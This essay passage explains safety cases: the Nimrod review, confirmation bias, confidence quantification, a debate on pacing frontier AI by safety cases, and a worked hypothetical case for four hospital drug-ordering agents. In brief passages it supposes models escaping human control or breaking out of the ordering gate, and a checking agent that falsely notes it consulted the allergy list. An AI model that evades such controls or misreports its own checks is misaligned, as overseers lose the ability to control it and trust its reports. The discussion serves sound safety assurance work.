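In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He complained that trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones in military safety cases, and that audits covered the process but not the substance. He had seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also repeated a warning from Tim Kelly about diagrams in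 which the claim that all identified hazards have been dealt with is supported only by a reference to the hazard log, when the real position is more complicated.

Haddon-Cave still thinks safety cases are invaluable when people use them properly. His review recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would set out to manage risks instead of assuming safety.

### Confirmation bias and fallacies

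Renaming the safety case might help a little with confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and a team asked to make that argument will naturally look for evidence that supports it. According to Andrew Rae in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson also thinks the regulator may fall into the same frame of mind as the people presenting the evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

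Peter Ladkin replied to Rae by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in America don't suffer badly from the same bias. That was a fair question in 2014, but it has been a weaker defence since the two 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing employees had approved parts of that design on the regulator's behalf.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* gives the fullest reply. Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, but he thinks Leveson neglects the remedy, which is a capable regulator who challenges the safety case rigorously. He adds that prescriptive rules also face the difficulty of proving safety, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also disputes her statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. She gave no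 source, and he says the published North Sea figures don't support it.

Wilkinson seems to be right about the accident rates. His answer to confirmation bias is less useful to a hospital whose safety case goes to a committee of colleagues, some of whom may have chosen the agents. The hospital could assign one person to argue that the agents are unsafe and have that person report to someone outside the project. Leveson's STPA also helps counter the bias because it starts from possible losses.

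Besides being biased, people can reason badly from good evidence. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found that fallacies were frequent and followed common patterns, which a reviewer can look for. In the hospital, a fallacious argument might be "no nurse has reported a harmful order, so the agents haven't sent any" or "each agent passed its tests, so the four are safe together".

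### Do safety cases make anything safer?

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, even though they have reason to defend them as researchers at York, where GSN was developed. They consider accounts of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews about people's own experience.

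Wilkinson quotes a more encouraging 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the idea that Britain's offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Views were mixed on whether the rules had improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

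Better evidence would be hard to get because major accidents are rare and no company will build two identical refineries to compare ways of regulating them. Habli and colleagues also note that safety cases take money and effort that could go to other safety work. Safety cases should therefore be compared with alternatives, such as detailed standards for one type of product, rather than with doing nothing.

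Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and suggested that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. This is close to Haddon-Cave's risk case. It would also suit the hospital, which has already learned a lot by writing its argument down, including that its list of harmful orders omitted orders for the wrong drug.

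### Reviewing in stages

SCSC divides a review into four steps and an audit. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks its structure for loops and unsupported claims. In the third step, the reviewer checks whether the writer has explained the reasoning well enough to follow. In the fourth, the reviewer tries to defeat the argument. Checking the explanation first saves effort, because a badly explained argument may look weak when it isn't. SCSC also advises starting the review early, while the strategy is still easy to change.

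For the fourth step, SCSC names six qualities that affect how well the premises support the conclusion. The hospital's safety case could fall short on any of them.

| Quality | What the reviewer asks | A problem the hospital might have |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support reach the whole claim? | The tests include tablets but no injections |
| Dependency | Are separate lines of evidence really separate? | Two test reports use the same faulty dose table |
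| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too broad to be useful? | The agents are safe "when every record is complete" |
| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | A supplier's training procedure stands in for an error rate |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this system? | The tests used last month's model |
| Robustness | Would a small change in the evidence reverse the conclusion? | The error rate is only just under the limit |

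SCSC wants reviewers to name the specific weakness, because "insufficient argument" gives the writer nothing to work on.

In the audit, the reviewer looks at the evidence itself to check that it exists and supports the claim. In SCSC's example, if a claim reads "All hazards have been closed out in the hazard log", the reviewer should look in the log. A reviewer who did this for the Nimrod would have found that 40% of the hazards were still open.

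### Following one doubt to the end

A good reviewer also looks for facts that the writer left out. Suppose the hospital claims that its checking agent misses about 43% of harmful orders, because it approved 86 of the 200 that clinicians found among 20,000 orders. The reviewer then learns that the clinicians could see the agent's verdicts. If an approval made them less watchful, they may have overlooked some of the harmful orders that the agent missed, in which case the true miss rate would be higher.

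This is a defeater for the step from the evidence to the claim. To answer it, the hospital takes a random sample of 2,000 from the roughly 19,700 orders that the agent approved and the clinicians judged harmless. Two other clinicians read the sample without seeing the verdicts and find nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule, about 30 harmful orders could still be hidden among the 19,700. If so, the checking agent would have missed 116 out of 230, or about half, before allowing for chance in the original 200. The hospital can narrow the range by rereading more orders, or change its claim to "misses no more than about 60%", which leaves room for both kinds of error.

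The new claim resolves the first doubt, but the reviewer has a second one because both groups of clinicians relied on the patient record. If a patient has a penicillin allergy that nobody recorded, an order for penicillin looks harmless to the agents and to every clinician who checks it. Rereading the same records can't reveal the allergy, so the defeater remains unresolved until the hospital finds different evidence, for example by asking 300 patients about their allergies and comparing the answers with their records.

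Engineers have two related methods for keeping track of such doubts. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows as the writer removes reasons for doubt. The hospital would record that it had eliminated one of two doubts. This makes the unfinished work visible, but the count doesn't measure how important each doubt is, so a safety case could eliminate 19 small doubts out of 20 and leave the one that leads to a death.

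Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets a more demanding standard. The writer has to search for defeaters so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision, then justify accepting any doubt that remains. The writer must also assess how well each item of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. An agent that drops allergies only from untidy notes will pass a test on 200 tidy notes as easily as one that never drops them, so a pass barely helps a reviewer tell which agent the hospital has.

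By this standard, the unrecorded allergies matter only if they could change the decision to use the agents. They could, because the hospital's agents don't ask patients about allergies before prescribing. Doctors who prescribe by hand rely on the same record, but they often ask. The reviewer should therefore not let the hospital set this doubt aside.

### Putting a number on confidence

A manager with dozens of claims and a few unresolved doubts to weigh might prefer a single figure, such as "92% confident that the system is safe". Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them for NASA. Typically, an analyst scores each item of evidence and a formula combines the scores into one for the top claim.

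Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit the test.

One technique scores the support for a claim from 0 to 1, with separate scores for the evidence against it and for uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway applied the technique to an argument with 21 hazards.

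| Version of the argument | Support for the claim that all hazards are dealt with |
|---|---|
| Fairly good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 |
| The same, but with an operating history that counts strongly against safety | 0.777 |
| Strong evidence that one hazard remains | 0.765 |
| The same, but with 19 of the other hazards listed as one | 0.079 |

In the third version, someone has good reason to think that a hazard remains, such as penicillin for allergic patients in a hospital, but the score barely changes because 20 other hazards look fine. The fourth version describes the same system with the same evidence and differs only in how the analyst divided up the list, yet an argument that had just passed under this technique now fails.

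Another technique uses the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete as an input. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that input from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A reviewer who was almost certain that the hospital had missed a hazard would still get a reassuring figure.

The inventors offered little evidence that their techniques work. One team tested its technique on 31 master's students but used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to judge its accuracy. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its approach would lead to more accurate assessments, and 13 agreed. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique could fail in odd cases and still beat unaided judgement on average, but nobody had shown that any of these techniques did better on average. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different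 people get similar results, and whether systems with low scores later have more accidents.

Their criticism doesn't affect figures such as the 3/n bound, which comes from counting orders under conditions a reviewer can check. The numbers in these techniques instead come mostly from experts' opinions about how much each item of evidence is worth.

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried again to put numbers on confidence, this time for advanced AI. They applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, and used language models as a panel of experts to estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims. They found this hard, though trying to do it could improve the safety case. A panel of models makes the estimates easier to repeat, but models share many errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate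 is right. The hospital would do better to give its managers the measured rates and a short list of the remaining doubts.

### Westover's case against pacing by safety case

Some people in the AI industry want to pace AI development (slow it deliberately) and use safety cases to decide when to continue. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors weren't convinced, the company would halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) argues against this plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project.

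Westover's first objection is that deployment is only one source of danger, since somebody could steal a company's methods or the model itself before then. A test at deployment may also come too late. He compares relying on one to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Rivals and other countries also find it harder to believe a company that promises to stop later than one that has already slowed down.

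The second objection is that nobody yet knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". He wants governments to start with blunter measures, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

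Supporters of safety cases can partly answer the first objection, because OpenAI's September guidelines already apply before and during training, and a company could add protection against theft to the documents the guidelines require. The second objection is harder to answer. Supporters might reply that if no convincing case exists, honest auditors will refuse every dangerous model, and the plan will slow development after all. Westover himself lists pausing for too long as a lesser risk. The disagreement is then mostly about whether auditors will dare to refuse. Offshore regulators have the legal power to reject a safety case, and Wilkinson thinks their challenge works. But QinetiQ, which was also supposed to be independent, approved reports it hadn't read.

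Blunt rules are easier to check, because an inspector can verify a model's age without judging an argument. But they are also crude, since a model's age is a poor guide to its danger. For the most capable models, Westover's argument is currently stronger, because a test that nobody knows how to pass honestly does little to restrain people when so many of them want a pass.

Much of this doesn't carry over to the hospital. The hospital isn't developing models, so it has no research to pace and no new model for anyone to steal. It only has to show that harmful orders rarely reach the pharmacy, not that a language model is safe in general. It can measure how often they do, limit that with a gate and fall back on doctors. But this argument assumes that the agents can't get around the gate. If the hospital used a model capable of breaking out of its software, it would face the problem that Westover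 describes. The hospital's reviewer also faces the same kind of pressure to approve, because a manager who has already paid for the agents will want a yes. The hospital should therefore set its limits before anyone sees the results.

### Language models as reviewers

Safety cases are slow to review. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from the rules, and had four language models review GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

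Most of the models gave fairly good reviews, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help the writer. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the results. Today's models are much stronger and may well make fewer of these mistakes. However, the study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can do well on all three and still miss the most important flaw.

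The hospital could test for this by removing one important hazard from each of ten finished safety cases and counting how many of the gaps a model detects. Even a good score would need some caution, because the hospital can only remove hazards somebody has already thought of. Models are probably most useful for tedious checks, such as whether each test report names the model version the hospital runs. The reviewing model should also differ from the ones behind the hospital's agents, because a model prone to the same mistakes may fail to detect them.

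### Agents that write evidence about themselves

Reviewers normally assume that people examine the system and that the system takes no part in the examination. Dykstra argues that agents break this assumption, because they now write tests, summarise incidents and explain their own actions. In one of his examples, an update to an automated insulin delivery system, clinicians and regulators may depend on material that AI helped to produce.

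Agents' explanations are a particular problem. People often hesitate or admit that they don't know, and their colleagues learn to notice. Dykstra points out that a language model writes about as fluently whether or not it has good grounds, and that its explanation may not match what produced the output. Responsibility differs too, because a pharmacist who approves an order can be held to account for it, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the hospital has decided who is.

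One of Dykstra's design principles is "decoupled evidence". In the hospital, this could mean that ordinary software logs every record an agent opens and every order it sends, in a file the agents can't change. Suppose the checking agent approves 1,000 orders and writes "checked against the allergy list" beside each one. If the log shows that it opened the list for only 940 of them, 60 of those statements are false. A reviewer who had only the agent's notes would count all 1,000 as evidence of safety.

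## A safety case for the four-agent hospital system, worked through

The following safety case is hypothetical, and all its counts are illustrative, like the earlier figures for this hospital. Suppose the hospital wants its four agents to send orders to the pharmacy without a clinician approving each one. Clinicians would see only the orders that the gate or the checking agent stops.

The hospital should write this case itself, even if it buys all four agents. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, want the health system to own the safety case, because supervision and rescue depend on local arrangements. Developers would supply evidence about each model version. English standards already divide the work similarly. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129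 is for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 is for the organisations that use it. NHS England also admits that the standards don't adequately address AI, and its focus groups listed complex system interactions among the gaps, so following DCB0160 wouldn't settle whether the four agents are safe together.

### The top goal

Goal 1 is "The four agents are acceptably safe to order medicines for adult inpatients without a clinician approving each order." Its context fixes what that means:

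- **Configuration.** Each agent has a fixed model version, reasoning setting, set of instructions and set of tools. The record agent can read the patient record but not write to it. Software clears the agents' memory after every order. An order that the checking agent rejects goes to a clinician and never back to the ordering agent.
- **Operating limits.** The agents work on adult wards only, at about 1,000 orders a day and never more than 100 an hour. They don't order warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A doctor who can order by hand is always on duty.
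- **Accepted risk.** At most one order in 10,000 is harmful when it reaches the pharmacy, or about one every ten days. Needed medicines go unordered no more often than they did when doctors placed every order.

The hospital states the main risk as a rate because the usual scoring grid is too vague. The NHS's *Core Information Standard* has a grid that turns likelihood and consequence into a score from 1 to 5, but the same hazard can get different scores depending on whether the hospital judges likelihood per order or per month. Suppose the hospital rates the consequence of a harmful order as "major", and each order has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. For a single order, that chance fits the grid's description of "low" likelihood, which gives a score of 3. Over a month of 30,000 orders, at least one harmful order is almost certain, so the likelihood is "very high" and the score is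 5.

### Why the argument doesn't go agent by agent

The hospital argues first from the limits that ordinary software enforces, because the gate's guarantee also covers orders that nobody tested. It then argues from the measured behaviour of the whole group, which covers mistakes that no written rule can define, such as choosing the wrong drug. It argues from the checks last, and credits them only for errors that somebody has measured them catching.

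Each agent's error rate depends on what the other agents write, so the hospital rejected a main argument with one goal per agent, each supported by a supplier's report.

A report on one agent can also mislead by itself. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the coded records of 277 patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a prescribing problem, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a checker with 100% sensitivity. But its output was fully correct for only 46.9% of the 277. Most failures came from misjudging the patient's situation, not from gaps in drug knowledge. In one case it recommended stopping a "duplicate" ramipril prescription, but the patient needed both tablets for a 3.75-milligram dose. Newer models probably do better, but a headline figure could still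 hide a similar gap.

Agreement among the agents isn't good evidence either. As *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) puts it, "agents can agree on an action that none is authorised to execute". The hospital used the suppliers' reports to choose its agents but doesn't cite those reports in the safety case.

### The goals and their evidence

Goals 2, 3 and 4 support Goal 1, and the numbered goals under each of them support that goal.

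| Goal | Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | **The limits enforced outside the agents are adequate** | Goals 2.1 to 2.4 | Incomplete |
| 2.1 | Every order from the agents passes through the gate | Only the gate has the pharmacy's credentials, and engineers tried every other route they could find | Supported only for this configuration |
| 2.2 | The gate applies its rules correctly | Tests of every rule, including with repeated orders and outdated records | Supported |
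| 2.3 | At most 1% of recorded weights are seriously wrong | Staff reweighed 300 patients and found no serious errors | Supported |
| 2.4 | Orders that each pass the gate rarely combine to cause harm | Only a running total for strong painkillers and a table of drug pairs | Undeveloped |
| **3** | **The whole group behaves acceptably in use** | Goals 3.1 to 3.4 | Incomplete |
| 3.1 | At most one order in 200 is harmful when it reaches the pharmacy | A dry run of 20,000 orders, with 56 harmful ones getting through | Supported only for this configuration |
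| 3.2 | A nurse gets an alert if a patient's usual insulin is still unordered two hours after admission | Tests of the timer | Supported |
| 3.3 | Other needed medicines rarely go unordered | None | Undeveloped |
| 3.4 | Errors that a plausible record conceals are rare | None | Undeveloped |
| **4** | **No check gets more credit than its measurements justify** | Goals 4.1 and 4.2 | Supported only for this configuration |
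| 4.1 | The checking agent misses no more than about 60% of the ordering agent's harmful orders | It approved 86 of 200, and other clinicians reread a sample of the approved orders | Supported only for this configuration |
| 4.2 | The checking agent records its verdict before it sees the ordering agent's reasons | Tests of the software that withholds the reasons | Supported |

Goal 3.1 originally included the accepted rate, which was one harmful order reaching the pharmacy per 10,000 orders proposed. In the dry run, the agents proposed 20,000 orders for real patients, and the software sent none of them. The ordering agent produced 200 harmful orders, and the checking agent approved 86 of these because it shared some of the ordering agent's blind spots. If the gate would have held 30 of those 86, the other 56 would have reached the pharmacy in live use. The accepted rate allows two for that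 number of proposed orders.

The true figure could be about 100 harmful orders in 20,000, allowing for chance and for any that the reviewing clinicians may have missed. The hospital can therefore defend only the claim that at most one order in 200 is harmful, a limit 50 times the accepted rate. At 1,000 orders a day, that could mean five harmful orders daily.

The 56 already accounts for the checking agent's work, so multiplying it by the agent's miss rate would count the same check twice. The hospital still needs the separate measurement in Goal 4.1, because it shows how much of the result depends on that agent.

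### The undeveloped goals

Liu and Liu give an example of permitted actions that combine into harm (Goal 2.4). A patient who takes warfarin is travelling when a blood test falls due. An agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task may remove the only reminder and leave nobody responsible for the test.

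The hospital has excluded warfarin, which removes this example but not others like it. Liu and Liu propose a ledger of obligations, in which the test would stay open, with a deadline and a named owner, until somebody verified the result or cancelled the test for a recorded reason. They haven't yet tested it on patients. The hospital would probably need such a ledger to develop Goal 2.4. It would probably also need a trial that followed patients through whole stays, because orders were judged one at a time in the dry run.

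A larger dry run wouldn't help with errors that a plausible record conceals, such as an unrecorded allergy (Goal 3.4), because the clinicians judging it would read the same records as the agents. Asking 300 patients about their allergies would supply some evidence, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong diagnosis that everybody has copied forward.

Because of the three undeveloped goals, Goal 1 would remain unproven even if the dry run had produced no harmful orders. The hospital could make the diagram look finished by redrawing these goals as assumptions, but a reviewer shouldn't accept that. The hospital has no particular reason to believe that concealed errors are rare, and nobody can tell if they aren't.

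### Assumptions and withdrawal

The hospital does have reason to believe the following assumptions, and it can watch them.

| Assumption | Who or what watches it | What withdraws the case |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration matches the approved list | Software, before every order | Any difference |
| No unlisted agent or program can send orders | The head of IT security | One order at the pharmacy with no record at the gate |
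| Patients resemble those in the dry run | The clinical safety officer | A new type of ward, or a large shift in the drugs ordered |
| Clinicians reject the harmful orders that reach them | The chief pharmacist, using test orders that can't reach the pharmacy | Clinicians approve more than one harmful test order in 20 |
| Recorded weights stay accurate | Ward managers, who reweigh 100 patients a month | Two serious errors in one month |
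| A doctor can take over at any time | The duty manager | An unfilled shift or a failed drill |

The assumption about unlisted agents may be the least likely to hold in an ordinary hospital. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, cites a survey by Imprivata, which sells access-control software. Of the 250 American health care leaders surveyed, 72% reported that people deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. Brinsa also describes an AI note-taker that joined a meeting at an Ontario hospital through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier. It emailed a summary and transcript about seven patients to 65 people. The gate would stop a tool like this from sending an order, but if the tool could add notes to patient records, the record agent might summarise them.

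People's habits can undermine an assumption too. Kelly and McDermid give the example of British train drivers, who may learn to cancel a warning buzzer without thinking if it sounds too often. A safety argument that relies on their response then becomes invalid, although the equipment is the same. The figure of 56 also depends on how clinicians respond, because an order is counted as stopped once the software has sent it to a clinician.

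When any of these events occurs, the gate holds every order from the agents, and doctors enter orders by hand. Software makes the switch because, as Liu and Liu note, an alert alone doesn't necessarily change what an agent is allowed to do. They count a takeover as complete only when a clinician understands the patient's situation and has accepted responsibility for the unfinished work. Under their scheme, the agents would restart only after a person explicitly reauthorised them. The hospital can practise by interrupting the agents at random and timing the handover.

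### Changing the checking agent's model

Suppose the supplier withdraws the checking agent's model and the hospital installs its successor, changing nothing else. Kelly and McDermid split the work on the safety case into a damage phase, in which engineers find what the change affects, and a recovery phase, in which they repair the argument. A repair can cause more damage, so engineers may have to repeat both phases several times.

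The change first affects the list of model versions, which is context for Goal 1, so it formally challenges the whole case. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, finds that existing methods overestimate in this way how much of a safety case is affected. To narrow this down, the hospital asks whether each piece of evidence depended on anything the checking agent did.

| Goals | Effect of the new model | Reason |
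|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (harmful orders from the whole group) and 4.1 (the checking agent's misses) | Lose their evidence | Both counts depend on which orders the old model approved |
| 2.1 (every order passes through the gate) | Stands once engineers repeat the search for other routes | A more capable model might find one |
| 2.2, 2.3, 3.2 and 4.2 (gate rules, weights, insulin timer, verdict first) | Stand | The evidence concerns ordinary software or the records |
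| 2.4, 3.3 and 3.4 (combinations, missing medicines, concealed errors) | Remain undeveloped | They had no adequate evidence to lose |

Two counts from the dry run also remain valid. The ordering agent never sees the checking agent's verdicts, so its 200 harmful orders are still a fair sample of its mistakes, and the gate would still hold 80 of them. If the hospital assumes the new checking agent stops none of the rest, 120 harmful orders get through, which is about one order in 170, or six a day. The hospital can state this figure before testing the new model. The new agent can't directly make the figure worse, because it can only stop orders.

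The checking agent could still do harm by stopping too many good orders. Normand and colleagues' model raised false alarms about 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem, or 17%. A checking agent that rejected good orders at that rate would send clinicians about 170 orders a day that didn't need their review. Clinicians might then start approving orders without reading them, which could invalidate an assumption that the change had seemed not to affect.

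Recovery takes fairly little work because the hospital kept the 20,000 proposed orders and the clinicians' judgements of them. It can run the new model on the same orders without new clinical review. It should do so several times, because Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times per patient and got highly consistent results for only 14.2% of patients.

Suppose the new model approves 60 of the 200 harmful orders, and the gate holds 10 of those. The checking agent's miss rate falls from 43% to 30%, but the number of harmful orders that get through falls only from 56 to 50, because the gate was already holding 20 of the 26 extra orders that the new model catches.

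A new reasoning setting needs the same treatment as a new model. Normand and colleagues' main model scored an average of 0.426 at low reasoning effort, 0.459 at medium and 0.435 at high. A new model for the record agent would take much more work, because it would also change the ordering agent's mistakes, and the hospital would have to repeat the dry run and the clinical review.

### The decision

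The case doesn't support Goal 1, so the hospital shouldn't let the agents order without approval. It does support a trial in which a doctor approves every order.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, describe five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. These two arrangements fall on either side of the boundary between the third and fourth levels. At the third, software prepares an action and a person authorises it for that particular patient. At the fourth, the software acts within set bounds without such authorisation. Liu and Liu regard moving up a level as optional.

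Approval alone would be a weak safeguard, because a doctor who sees the agents' order first may be inclined to agree with it. Normand and colleagues concluded that agreement between the clinician and the system in their study was probably inflated because the clinician could see the system's answers while judging them. In the trial, the doctor should therefore enter a drug and dose before the software shows what the agents propose. If the two orders match, the order goes to the pharmacy. If they differ, the doctor decides, and a pharmacist reviews any order that the doctor changed to match the agents.

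This saves the doctors no time, but it keeps the risk close to that of ordinary prescribing, because the agents can cause harm only by persuading a doctor to abandon a better order. Doctors can also ask patients about allergies, so the trial relies much less on the undeveloped goals. The trial would also show how often doctors write harmful orders themselves, which the hospital doesn't yet know.

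The trial could start on a few adult wards with 200 orders a day. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of staged testing, which increases exposure to possible harm gradually. After 100 days the hospital would have another 20,000 proposals to learn from. It could then fix the most common causes of harmful proposals, for example by letting the checking agent read the patient record directly. It could trace each fix through the safety case as it did with the new model.

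To show by counting that the system meets the accepted rate of harmful orders, the hospital would need to run about 30,000 consecutive orders through one unchanged configuration without a harmful order getting past the checking agent and the gate. That would take 150 days at the trial's pace, and the present agents would almost certainly fail this test. The hospital would also have to develop the three missing goals. Until then, the gate should refuse any order that a doctor hasn't approved.
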